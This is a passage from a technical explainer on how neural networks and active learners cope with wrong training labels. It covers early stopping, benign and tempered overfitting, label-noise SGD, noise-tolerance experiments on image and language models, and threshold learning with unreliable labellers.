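Labels can be wrong in any way, not just at random, as long as no more than a share Δ/8 of the labels in each cluster are wrong. Each wrong label is off by at most 2, so together they shift the cluster's average label by at most Δ/4, which still leaves it nearest to the right class. Dialect banter that labellers mistake for abuse 70% of the time would exceed this limit if it formed its own cluster.

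The theorem allows 25% of the labels in each cluster to be wrong with two classes at −1 and +1, and 2.8% with ten evenly spaced classes. Priebe and colleagues contrast this with the 90% limit for ten classes under symmetric noise. The 90% limit assumes randomly spread errors and unlimited data, whereas Li and colleagues' theorem covers the worst arrangement of errors in a finite set.

Li and colleagues also prove that to memorise wrong labels, a network's weights must move far from their starting values. If two inputs lie a distance ε apart and their labels differ by Δ, the weights must move roughly Δ/ε to fit both. So the more closely a mislabelled message resembles its correctly labelled neighbours, the further the weights must move.

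Real images are less neatly clustered, but they do seem to have a few strong directions and many weak ones. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes and cars, the team examined how a network's outputs respond to changes in its roughly 270,000 parameters. Only 10 to 20 directions were more than a tenth as strong as the strongest. In another test, they gave random labels to half the images in a set of handwritten digits, which made about 45% of the labels wrong. The early-stopped network still gave the true digit for nearly all the training images.

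A team can decide when to stop training by tracking accuracy on held-out examples. These don't need clean labels if the noise is symmetric, by Angluin and Laird's argument, but the team then needs more examples to measure accuracy reliably.

Memorisation can also be limited without stopping training early. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed memorisation the most without hurting accuracy on real data. Liu and colleagues record the network's earlier predictions and add a term to the loss that rewards agreement with them. On mislabelled examples, this term counteracts the effect of the wrong label, and it prevented memorisation in their CIFAR-10 run. The method relies on the early predictions being right, so it would reinforce any error that the network had already learned as a pattern.

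### What happens without stopping?

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by how their test error behaves as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error still falls to the lowest achievable level, catastrophic if the model ends up no better than random guessing, and tempered if the error settles in between.

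Copying the label of the nearest training example is a simple tempered method. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the copied label is wrong about 20% of the time, however many examples there are. A majority vote among the nearest neighbours brings the error down to the lowest achievable level if the number of voters slowly increases as the data grow.

Mallinar and colleagues found that networks trained to fit their labels perfectly behave like the copying method. They trained a large image network to tell animals from vehicles, varying the share of flipped labels and increasing the size of the training set. The test error did not fall to zero as the training set grew, and in their classification experiments it rose roughly one for one with the share of flipped labels. A network that fits its training labels perfectly can be wrong about as often as its labellers, even when it always gives its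 most probable answer.

The same architecture can be close to benign if training stops early. On handwritten digits, a network trained for one pass approached zero error as the amount of data grew, while an identical network trained to a perfect fit did not. In another experiment, where the network predicted a number instead of a class, test error began to rise once training error fell below the level that the noise makes unavoidable, because the network could then improve its fit only by fitting noise.

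Priebe and colleagues' guarantee covers only networks whose predicted probabilities converge to the noisy label frequencies. A network that reproduces every training label no longer matches those frequencies, so it does not contradict the guarantee.

Mallinar and colleagues explain the three outcomes with kernel regression, a method that predicts from a weighted combination of similarities to the training examples. Very wide networks behave like kernel regression in a limiting case. Suppose the strengths of the directions in the data, ranked from strongest to weakest, fall as 1/i^k for some k above 1. If the model fits every label exactly, its squared error on new noisy data tends to k times the variance of the noise, whereas a perfect model's error would equal that variance. For one common kernel, k is about 1 + 1/d, where d is the dimension of the data, so the excess error is small when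 d is large. If the strengths fall faster than any such power, the error grows without limit. With a fixed penalty on large parameters, the excess error disappears as the amount of data grows. The derivation uses approximations from physics, which the team checked by simulation.

Most proofs of benign overfitting assume roughly as many dimensions as examples, or more. A project that keeps collecting labels for the same kind of message eventually has many more examples than dimensions, so those proofs no longer apply. The evidence for networks is experimental and comes from data sets of moderate size, so Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether overfitting is benign on some tasks even when the network fits its training labels perfectly.

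### Does label noise lead SGD to flatter solutions?

A large network has many parameter settings that fit its training labels perfectly. Some are flat, meaning the loss rises slowly as the parameters move away from them, and others are sharp, meaning it rises quickly. Label noise can affect which kind SGD finds.

A model that predicts the number 1 by multiplying two parameters, u and v, has zero loss whenever u × v = 1. One measure of sharpness, the total curvature of the loss, is u² + v² at these points, so u = v = 1 is the flattest positive solution. If training starts at u = 2 and v = 0.5 with clean labels, the gradient is zero and the parameters don't change. If the label is instead 0.5 or 1.5, chosen at random at each step, then each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − γ²g², where γ is the learning rate and g is the gap between the prediction and the noisy label. At a learning rate of 0.1,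 u² − v² halves every few hundred steps, and the parameters drift towards the flattest solution.

Blanc and colleagues identified this drift in neural networks in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019), but only over distances too short to change what the model predicts. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) extends the result to longer distances. It proves that SGD with fresh label noise, started near a solution with almost no loss, comes close to a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on sharpness. The strength of the penalty is γσ²/B, where γ is the step size, σ² the variance of the noise and B the batch size. Larger steps and smaller batches therefore strengthen the penalty, but they also make wrong labels cancel less well.

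In this theorem, Damian and colleagues redraw the label noise at every step, so no label stays wrong long enough for the network to memorise it. In a labelled data set, however, a labeller's mistake stays the same on every pass, and once the network has fitted it, the gradient from that example vanishes.

The theorem also doesn't establish that flatter solutions are more accurate. In the example above, flat and sharp solutions all make the same prediction. Damian and colleagues connect their penalty to accuracy on new data only through a bound they call informal. In their experiments, they started a network from two solutions that fitted all the CIFAR-10 training labels but scored only 76% and 48% on new images. Training with fresh flips of 20% of the labels reduced sharpness and raised the first to the accuracy of ordinary SGD and the second to within one percentage point of it. The flatness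 may have caused the gain in accuracy, or the noise may have improved both separately.

### Language models, one pass and many

Early learning also occurs in language models, at least on some tasks. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on addition problems, some with wrong answers such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabelled problems. They then memorised the wrong answers, yet finished with near-perfect accuracy on new problems. This looks like benign overfitting, and it probably happens because a model can store one wrong sum without changing how it adds other numbers.

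Networks can also fit wrong labels faster than correct ones, as they did on arithmetic tasks in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026). Their accuracy on new problems improved substantially only long after they had fitted the whole training set, so stopping early would have given a model that had memorised its data and learned no rule. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) may explain this. It argues that a network tolerates noise better when its architecture suits the true rule more than it suits the errors. It adds that methods relying on early learning work better on random errors than on errors that depend on the class or the example.

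Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, specialised data set. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reviews earlier studies of how fine-tuning copes with wrong labels. One study found that the language model BERT goes through a settling phase between learning the pattern and memorising the noise. Another compared full fine-tuning with methods that train only a small number of parameters, at noise rates of 20% to 60%. The methods that train fewer parameters were generally more robust, and the researchers attributed this to these methods' limited capacity to memorise.

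The errors from wrong labels can be expected to cancel when the parameters do not depend on the label about to be used. This holds only on the first pass, so one pass over many labels is safer than many passes over a few, if the extra labels are affordable.

Repeating examples can also help. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same number of updates, a seven-billion-parameter model learning from long worked solutions improved its reasoning more with many passes over 200 examples than with one pass over a larger set. The gains levelled off only as the model approached full memorisation, which took about 16 passes. Repetition also has limits, and *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites a model whose progress levelled off after about ten passes over its mathematics data.

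Neither experiment added wrong labels, but a model that has memorised its worked solutions has presumably memorised the faulty ones too. This harms its answers to new problems if the overfitting is tempered rather than benign.

Accuracy alone may hide some of the damage. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a model fine-tuned for 20 passes kept a test accuracy above 70%, but its perplexity on the reference answers rose to 16. This means that, on average, it was as uncertain about each next piece of text as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely options.

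## How much label noise have networks tolerated in experiments?

With enough data, image networks have stayed above 90% accuracy when nearly nine labels in ten were wrong, as long as the errors were random. Human labeling errors can reduce accuracy several times as much as synthetic ones at the same noise rate. When researchers fine-tuned language models with 40% of the labels wrong, the results ranged from no drop in performance to complete collapse.

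### Adding random labels to a clean set

Rolnick and colleagues ran the best-known experiments in 2017. Earlier studies had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so every increase in noise also reduced the number of correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues instead kept all the correctly labelled examples and added α randomly labelled examples for each. They then tested the trained networks on correctly labelled data.

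| Data set | Classes | α | Share of labels wrong | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100 | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 82% | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 5 | 83% | over 70% (top five) |

"Top five" means that an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's five most probable.

With ten classes and 100 random labels for every clean one, about 10 of the random labels are right by chance. So about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, rather than 1, and each wrong class gets about 10.

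A lead of one label is too small to detect for a single image, because each count typically varies by about three by chance. But MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. Across all the images of one digit, the right label appears about 66,000 times and each wrong one about 60,000 times, and these totals vary by only a few hundred by chance. A network that treats similar images alike can therefore find the right label easily.

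Larger networks generally tolerated noise better. On MNIST at α = 100, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached about 40% accuracy, while a four-layer convolutional network reached 91%. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network lost accuracy more slowly than networks with four or six layers.

In most of these runs, the team reused the clean images as the added examples, so each image appeared once with its correct label and α times with a random one. Unlike an ordinary data set, this one is impossible to memorise, because no network can fit contradictory labels for the same image. To check whether this mattered, the team took 2,500 correctly labelled MNIST images and put the random labels on other images. The results were almost identical, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so this check could not go beyond an α of about 23.

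The source of the added images made more difference. Adding CIFAR-100 images with random CIFAR-10 labels reduced accuracy only half as much as adding randomly labeled images from CIFAR-10 itself. Adding randomly labeled images of pure static did no noticeable harm. This suggests that, for a message filter, random labels on irrelevant material matter less than random labels on the kind of message it has to classify.

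### When one wrong label is more common than the others

Labellers rarely spread their errors evenly. To imitate this, Rolnick and colleagues fixed α at 20 on MNIST and made some wrong labels more common than others. With evenly spread errors, the right label makes up 14.3% of all labels and each wrong label makes up 9.5%. They then raised the share of the most common wrong label in steps until it matched that of the right one.

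For most of this range, accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise. It collapsed only when the two labels were almost equally common. The averaging argument predicts this, because collecting more of the same data cannot break a tie between two labels.

The team also varied whether the most common wrong label was the digit that networks most often confuse with the right one, the digit they least often confuse with it, or a random digit. This made little difference, although errors that favoured confusable digits did slightly less harm than errors that favoured a random digit. Rolnick and colleagues suggest this may help explain why networks often do well on real noisy data.

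But in all these tests, the errors depended only on the digit, not on the handwriting. A messy 4 was no more likely to be labeled 9 than a neat one. The team also assumed that nobody chose the errors to do harm. Whether human feedback meets these conditions is central to the dispute over what the result implies for AI alignment.

### How many clean labels do networks need?

The total number of labels needed for 90% accuracy on MNIST grew roughly as (1 + α)², in line with the formula given earlier, so the number of clean labels grew roughly in proportion to 1 + α. At α = 100, the same rule gives about 18,000 clean labels, well within the size of MNIST, but 1.9 million labels in total.

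Training succeeded only above a critical amount of clean data. Beyond that amount, accuracy soon levelled off, and networks trained at different noise levels ended up about equally accurate. An 18-layer network on ImageNet showed a similar pattern. Larger batches and lower learning rates also helped.

Most projects have a fixed number of labels, so every wrong label takes the place of a correct one. If the same scaling holds, a project with 60,000 labels could still reach 90% on MNIST with about 85% of them wrong. Priebe and colleagues kept the number of labels fixed and trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. Accuracy fell very slowly until the noise rate neared the theoretical limit of 90%. They also tried noise that always moved a label to the next class, so that a mislabelled 3 became a 4. This lowers the limit to 50%, and the networks again tolerated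 noise up to about that point. Their proof assumes networks that converge to the noisy label frequencies, but they did nothing to ensure this in the experiments.

Other experiments on the same digits gave much worse results. In those of Ghosh and colleagues, networks trained with cross-entropy memorised wrong labels and fell below 60% accuracy at a noise rate of 60%. The damage therefore depends on how long the network trains and with what settings, as well as on the noise rate. Rolnick and colleagues tried four learning rates at every noise level and reported the best result for each.

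Such comparisons are hard to make without clean test labels. At α = 100, a perfect classifier agrees with 10.9% of the noisy labels, a 91% accurate one with 10.8%, and a random guesser with 10%. Distinguishing 91% accuracy from 81% requires detecting a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, which takes hundreds of thousands of noisy test labels. Rolnick and colleagues therefore say that training on noisy labels still requires test sets that experts have checked.

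### Do human errors do more harm than synthetic ones?

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, compared the two directly. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers per image. The team treated the original labels as correct, and by that standard individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time.

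The resulting data set, CIFAR-10N, comes in several versions. One uses the majority label of the three workers, which lowers the noise rate to 9%. Another uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, which raises the rate to 40%. This version deliberately collects mistakes, so it is noisier than ordinary labelling. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image by choosing among 100 classes, and 40% of the labels were wrong.

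For each version, the team made synthetic labels with the same rates of confusion between classes. If workers labeled a tenth of the trucks as cars, the team mislabeled a tenth of them too, but picked those trucks at random instead of picking the ones that look most like cars. The team then trained the same kind of 34-layer network on both sets of labels, using ordinary cross-entropy. The synthetic figures in the table were calculated from the human figures and the published gaps, and the 18% row averages three sets of labels.

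| Data set | Noise rate | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, synthetic errors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 92.9% | 92.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10N | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10N | 18% | 85.5% | 91.0% | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10N | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 76.7% | 76.7% | – |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% | 1.2 |

On CIFAR-10, a noise rate of 18% lowered accuracy by about 2 points when the errors were synthetic and by 7 when human workers made them. Human errors at a rate of 9% lowered accuracy almost as much as synthetic errors at 40%. Because the same classes are confused equally often in both sets of labels, the difference must come from which images the workers got wrong.

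Wei and colleagues confirmed that the errors depend on the image. They used a network to sort each class's images into five groups of similar images, and found that workers' error patterns differed between the groups far more than chance would explain. The published noise rates also support this. If the three workers had erred independently, with errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, majority voting would have cut the noise from 18% to about 6%. It cut the noise only to 9%, so the workers must have tended to mislabel the same images or choose the same wrong classes.

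The networks also memorised human errors more readily than synthetic ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to workers making mistakes on ambiguous or misleading images. If many mislabelled trucks look like cars, a network can fit all those errors with one rule instead of storing each separately, and that rule will cause errors on new trucks.

On CIFAR-100, synthetic errors were almost as harmful as human ones, with a gap of only 1.2 points. One possible reason is that, with so many similar classes, most of the harm comes from confusions between classes. Workers swapped snakes and worms about 20% of the time. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was a wrong one, which standard training would teach the network to repeat. However, some of the 40% of labels counted as wrong are debatable. In several pictures a man is holding a flatfish, and "man" counts as an error because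 the official label is "flatfish".

Methods designed for noisy labels narrowed the gap or reversed it. The early-learning method of Liu and colleagues, which rewards agreement with the network's earlier predictions, did slightly better with human errors than with synthetic ones on CIFAR-10. DivideMix, which treats images as unlabelled if their labels look unreliable, reached about 95% accuracy with 18% human noise, higher than ordinary training achieved on clean labels. It also uses two networks and blends training images, so part of that lead may be unrelated to label noise.

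### Language models fine-tuned on wrong labels

Pretraining gives a language model much of what it needs for a simple classification task, so one might expect the model to tolerate wrong labels well. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested three models on telling positive reviews from negative ones. Each model was trained on 10,000 reviews with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels flipped, then evaluated on a clean test set.

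| Model | Parameters | Clean labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

At 20% noise, the models lost between 0.6 and 3.7 points. At 40%, the results were erratic. When the team repeated the Llama-2 run with three other random seeds, which change the starting values and the order of the data, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The best of these runs shows that the model could still learn the task from these labels, so the collapse probably came from unstable training rather than a lack of information. The lowest score is below the 50% expected from guessing, which may be because the model has to write out the label and some of its answers were neither "positive" nor "negative".

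The same team also tested question answering and translation, replacing correct answers with ones taken at random from other examples. These wrong answers are spread over thousands of possibilities, so each should be far less common than the right one. Llama-2's translations fit this expectation. Their score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, fell only from 52.0 to 50.4 at 40% noise. But its question answering score dropped from 85.7 to 52.2 at 30% noise, then recovered to 73.9 at 40%. When scores swing this much, single runs cannot give a reliable tolerance limit.

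In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) studied a smaller model, of about 395 million parameters, that assigns a message to one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. They fine-tuned it on 2,818 examples and tested it on 1,065 others. A language model wrote all the examples and their labels, so the results are not direct evidence about human labellers.

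The model was 86.9% accurate with clean labels. Random errors at rates of 10%, 20% and 40% lowered its accuracy by 0.2, 3.4 and 8.7 points. The drop at 10% was too small to distinguish from chance, and each result with noisy labels comes from a single run. A simple classifier based on word and letter sequences was almost as accurate with clean labels, but its accuracy fell by 19.5 points at 40% noise. As in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, the larger network lost less accuracy.

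Khan and Misri also tested errors that always replaced an option with the one the model was most likely to confuse it with. At a 20% rate, these lowered performance by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random errors. Rolnick and colleagues found confusable errors slightly less harmful than random ones, but they spread the errors for each class over several others, whereas Khan and Misri replaced each option with a single alternative. Concentrating the errors in this way may have caused the larger drop. Khan and Misri did not test a fixed but randomly chosen alternative, which would have shown whether it did.

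They also estimated how many clean examples would give the same accuracy as the 2,818 noisy ones. With 20% random errors, it would take about 1,098, or 39% as many, while the formula predicts 49% to 61% for questions with three to twelve options. With confusable errors, it would take only about 455, or 16%, while the formula would give 36%. Both estimates rely on a curve fitted to a few runs, but they suggest that noise can do more harm in a small data set than the formula implies.

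The model's confidence also changed in a way that accuracy does not show. Trained on clean labels, the model was overconfident, with an average confidence 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 40% random errors, its average confidence was 24.3 points below its accuracy. We would expect this if the model learns how often labellers choose each option. However, Khan and Misri also adjusted the model's confidence using labels that contained errors, which may have caused part of the shift.

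### Wrong solutions and wrong advice

When a model learns from written answers, a single example can be partly right and partly wrong. In a test described in *Shape of Thought* (2025), a large model wrote deliberately flawed solutions to mathematics problems, with invented formulas and wrong final answers. Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, then trained on mixtures in which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the solutions were flawed. Its accuracy fell steadily as the flawed share rose, but at 25% it still improved about as much as it did with correct solutions written by people. *Shape of Thought* suggests this is because text written by a similar model is easier to learn from. If so, the comparison reflects style as well as correctness, and does not show that the flaws were harmless.

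Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding, financial, medical or legal advice, of which between 10% and 90% were correct. In the financial, medical and legal domains, performance rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct data and then levelled off. The paper recommends using at least 50% correct data.

The evidence for this threshold is weak. Ouyang and colleagues report in the abstract that 10% to 25% of incorrect data badly damages performance, but in the results section they call the effect of the same amount insignificant. They used a language model to score performance on 100 questions per domain. They also had no model fine-tuned entirely on correct data and used GPT-4o without fine-tuning as their "100% correct" point, so they cannot separate the harm done by wrong examples from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

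### When errors depend on the text

Most of these language experiments chose the examples to mislabel without regard to their content, but human labellers are more likely to mislabel sarcasm or an unfamiliar dialect. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work on BERT, which tolerated synthetic label noise but did substantially worse when errors depended on the text. Khan and Misri cite a similar finding for models that pick out names in text, which tolerated real errors by experts, crowd workers and automatic systems considerably less well than simulated ones.

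In the GPT-2 experiment, accuracy was 82.3% when the team flipped 40% of the labels at random, but 75.5% when they flipped the same share on examples selected for their influence on the model. An active learner also looks for the examples that will teach it most, so labelling mistakes on its chosen examples could do more harm than the same number of mistakes in a random sample.

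## What changes when the learner chooses which examples are labelled?

An active learner can find a good classifier with far fewer labels than a passive one, so each label affects the result more. Random errors still cancel if the learner takes small steps or asks several people each question. But much of the saving in labels disappears when labellers are close to guessing on messages near the decision boundary, because those are the messages an active learner asks about.

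### Finding a threshold

Suppose every message has a known severity score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A message is harmful if its score is above an unknown threshold, which the learner has to find to within 0.001.

A passive learner gets labels for randomly chosen messages and finds the gap between the highest harmless score and the lowest harmful one. With n correct labels, the gap is about 2/n wide on average, so the learner needs about 2,000 labels to narrow it to 0.001.

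An active learner can use bisection. It first asks about a message with a score of 0.5. If the labeller calls the message harmful, the threshold lies below 0.5 and the learner next asks about 0.25. Otherwise, it asks about 0.75. Each answer halves the interval, so ten correct answers narrow it to 1/1,024. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) explains that the number of labels grows in proportion to 1/ε for the passive learner, where ε is the permitted error rate, but only to log(1/ε) for the active one, which theorists call an exponential saving.

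Bisection cannot tolerate mistakes. At η = 0.2, all ten answers are right only 11% of the time. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the first labeller wrongly calls the message at 0.5 harmless. The learner moves to 0.75, and its later moves add up to at most 0.25, so it ends up near 0.5 even if every other answer is correct.

One remedy is to repeat each question, as *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) does in an example of binary search with random answers. If the learner asks 15 independent people and takes the majority answer, the majority is wrong 0.4% of the time at η = 0.2. The ten questions need 150 labels, and the search fails at most about 4% of the time. At η = 0.4, the learner needs about 170 people per question for the same reliability.

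A standard result of information theory is that a yes-or-no answer that is wrong 20% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits of information, so any strategy needs roughly 35 answers to locate the threshold reliably. A learner can get closer to this minimum than voting does by keeping a probability for every possible position of the threshold and always asking about the median. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy credit Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974) with showing that active learning can exponentially reduce the number of labels needed to learn a threshold when the noise rate stays below a fixed value less than 1/2.

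A third kind of learner works like SGD. It asks about a message at its current estimate, then moves down if the answer is "harmful" and up if it is "harmless", with each step shorter than the last. If step t has length 0.5/t and the estimate starts at 0.5, the same wrong first answer moves it to 1. Correct answers then move it to 0.75, 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 and 0.28, so it passes the threshold on the sixth answer overall.

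This learner can recover from any early mistake because its step sizes, 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on, have a sum that grows without limit. However many steps it has taken, the remaining ones could still cover any distance. Bisection halves its step size each time, so its remaining steps can cover only a finite distance.

This safety makes the learner slower. Once the estimate is near the threshold, each wrong answer pushes it off by one step, so its accuracy depends on the current step length. At η = 0.2, we can calculate that the estimate is within two steps of the threshold about 94% of the time. To be within 0.001 that often, the learner needs steps of 0.0005, which it reaches after 1,000 labels. That is almost seven times as many labels as bisection with voting needs, but the learner needs only one opinion per message and doesn't need to know the noise rate.

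The resemblance to SGD has a mathematical basis. The slope of a one-dimensional convex function is negative to the left of its minimum and positive to the right, so finding the minimum from noisy measurements of the slope's sign is the same problem as finding a threshold from noisy labels. *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Ramdas and Singh, 2015) uses this link to turn an optimisation method into a threshold learner that adapts to an unknown kind of noise, and to minimise functions of many variables by applying threshold learning to one coordinate at a time.

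### Uncertainty sampling as gradient descent

Real classifiers have many parameters, so their boundary is a surface instead of a single point. Uncertainty sampling still selects examples near the current boundary for labelling. Mussmann and Liang prove that, on average, the resulting updates reduce a smoothed version of the error rate.

The learner sees a stream of messages. Each message x has a score s(x), and the boundary lies at s(x) = 0. The learner requests a label with probability q(s(x)/r), where q is largest near zero and r sets the width of the band around the boundary. The loss is ψ(y × s(x)), a function of the label y = ±1 times the score.

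The ordinary error rate counts 1 for each message on the wrong side of the boundary and 0 for each on the right side. The smoothed error rate replaces this jump with a gradual rise:

Z_r(θ) = E[Q(−y × s(x)/r)]

E is the average over all messages, and Q(u) is the area under q to the left of u, divided by the total area A. A message far from the boundary still counts as almost exactly 0 or 1, while a message on the boundary counts as 1/2. As r shrinks, Z_r approaches the true error rate.

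The theorem states that if the learner chooses messages in this way, the expected gradient on the next label is

E[∇ℓ | requested] = k × ∇Z_r(θ), where k = −ψ′(0) × A × r/a

The number a is the share of messages for which the learner requests a label, and it must not be zero. For all the usual losses, ψ′(0) is negative, so k is positive. The theorem assumes that:

- q is continuous, symmetric around zero, and zero outside a limited range;
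- the loss is exactly linear for scores near zero;
- the score varies smoothly with the parameters and the features, and the features are bounded;
- r is small enough for the whole band to lie where the loss is linear.

The proof compares two averages. The gradient of the loss on one message is ψ′(y × s) × y × ∇s. Inside the band, ψ′ equals ψ′(0), so the average over requested messages is

(ψ′(0)/a) × E[q(s/r) × y × ∇s]

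Since the slope of Q is q/A, differentiating the smoothed error rate gives

∇Z_r = −(1/(A × r)) × E[q(s/r) × y × ∇s]

Both expressions contain the same average, so one is a multiple of the other. This makes sense because shifting the boundary slightly changes the prediction only for the messages it crosses, and those are the messages whose labels the learner requests.

Cross-entropy is not exactly linear near zero, but Mussmann and Liang state that dropping the linearity assumption adds only a term of order r²/a, which vanishes quickly as the band narrows.

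The learner in this analysis also retrains on all its labels after each new one, instead of taking a single gradient step. Its old parameters already minimised the loss on the old labels, so only the new label causes them to change. They move by −P⁻¹∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the new label's loss and P is a matrix that describes the average curvature of the total loss between the old and new parameters. Multiplying the gradient by P⁻¹ is called preconditioning, and it makes the step longer in some directions than in others. As labels accumulate, the curvature tends to grow and the steps shorten, much like those of the threshold learner.

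Mussmann and Liang also prove that, with strong enough regularisation, each update moves downhill on Z_r on average unless the gradient is close to zero. As the number of labels grows, the parameters from a randomly chosen step approach a point where the gradient of Z_r is zero. This second result also assumes that the parameters stay bounded and the learner always finds some messages in its band.

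### Adding wrong labels

The derivation extends easily to labels that are wrong at random. As in passive training, a noise rate of η(x) multiplies the average label by 1 − 2η(x). The expected gradient on a requested label becomes

(ψ′(0)/a) × E[(1 − 2η(x)) × q(s/r) × y × ∇s]

If the noise rate η is the same for every message, the factor 1 − 2η comes outside the average and the expected gradient is (1 − 2η) × k × ∇Z_r. The noise slows learning but doesn't change the direction of the expected update. This is approximately true even for cross-entropy, because predictions near the boundary are close to 0.5, where noise hardly distorts the cross-entropy gradient.

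If the noise rate varies, the learner instead follows the gradient of a weighted error rate, in which each message has a weight of 1 − 2η(x). An open threat with a noise rate of 1% has a weight of 0.98, while a sarcastic insult with a noise rate of 30% has a weight of 0.4. If no setting of the parameters can classify both kinds correctly, the learner tends to misclassify the sarcastic insults, because those mistakes add less to the weighted error rate. Dialect banter that most labellers take for abuse has a negative weight, so it still pushes the learner towards the wrong answer.

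Labels carry almost no signal where η(x) is close to 1/2. In the threshold example, suppose that labellers are less reliable on borderline messages, so that 1 − 2η(x) is ten times the distance from the threshold, up to a maximum of 0.6. The noise rate is still 20% far from the threshold, but at a distance of 0.001 it is 49.5%, and settling a single question takes on the order of 10,000 labels. The SGD-style learner also slows down, because its average movement shrinks as it approaches the threshold. Even with the best step length, it needs about 10,000 labels to reach a typical error of 0.001.

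This problem would barely affect the overall noise rate in a random sample, because only 12% of messages lie within 0.06 of the threshold, where the noise rate rises above 20%. But an active learner soon requests most of its labels for messages in that range.

### Bad local minima and the first labels

A smoothed error rate can have several minima, and gradient descent may settle in a poor one. Mussmann and Liang show this with four clusters of points that no straight boundary separates perfectly. The error rate has four local minima, at about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. They ran uncertainty sampling several times, each time starting from a different pair of labelled points, one from each class. Depending on the pair, the learner ended up at any of the four minima. Training on labels for randomly chosen points always led to an error of about 20%, because the logistic loss, the two-class form of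 cross-entropy, has a single minimum.

Uncertainty sampling can do better or worse than labelling everything. In Lewis and Gale's newswire experiment, classifiers trained on 999 chosen headlines scored higher on average than classifiers trained on the whole collection for six of the ten topics. A learner that minimises the error rate can ignore points far from the boundary, whereas a passive learner with a limited model may distort its boundary to fit them. But an active learner can miss a whole cluster far from its current boundary, because it never selects examples there for labelling.

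The initial labelled set strongly influences which minimum the learner reaches. Mussmann and Liang ran uncertainty sampling on 22 real data sets, with initial sets ranging from 2 to 7,000 labels and ten runs for each size. Larger initial sets lowered both the average final error and its variation between runs. On most data sets, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than random sampling at most initial set sizes.

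These runs measured where the learner settled, so they don't show how quickly it learned. A company with a small budget may still prefer uncertainty sampling. The theory suggests that the initial set should grow at least as fast as n^(2/3), where n is the total number of labels. If we ignore the unknown constant, that is 100 labels out of 1,000, or about 460 out of 10,000.

Wrong labels are another reason to use a larger initial set. At η = 0.2, an initial set of two messages contains at least one wrong label 36% of the time. If both are wrong, the first classifier may have its boundary in roughly the right place but classify the harmful side as harmless. With 100 initial labels, the errors largely cancel before the learner starts choosing examples.

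### How much of the saving survives noise?

Repeating each question preserves the exponential saving in labels only if a majority vote gives the right answer after a reasonable number of repeats. Kääriäinen (2006) worked out when this fails, and Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy summarise his results.

Noise has little effect on how many labels the learner saves by choosing examples if the noise rate stays below a fixed limit under 1/2 and the learner's set of classifiers includes the best possible one. *Robust Interactive Learning* (Balcan and Hanneke, 2011) cites Kääriäinen for the result that such noise changes the number of labels needed by at most constant and logarithmic factors. The constant factors can still be large, as the 170 people per question at η = 0.4 show.

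The saving disappears if the noise rate can come arbitrarily close to 1/2. Suppose all messages are copies of one ambiguous remark, which labellers call harmful either 51% or 49% of the time. The learner has no different messages to choose from, so it can only collect more labels for the same remark. It needs about 6,800 labels to identify the more common answer correctly 95% of the time. If labellers call the remark harmful with probability 1/2 ± ε, the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε².

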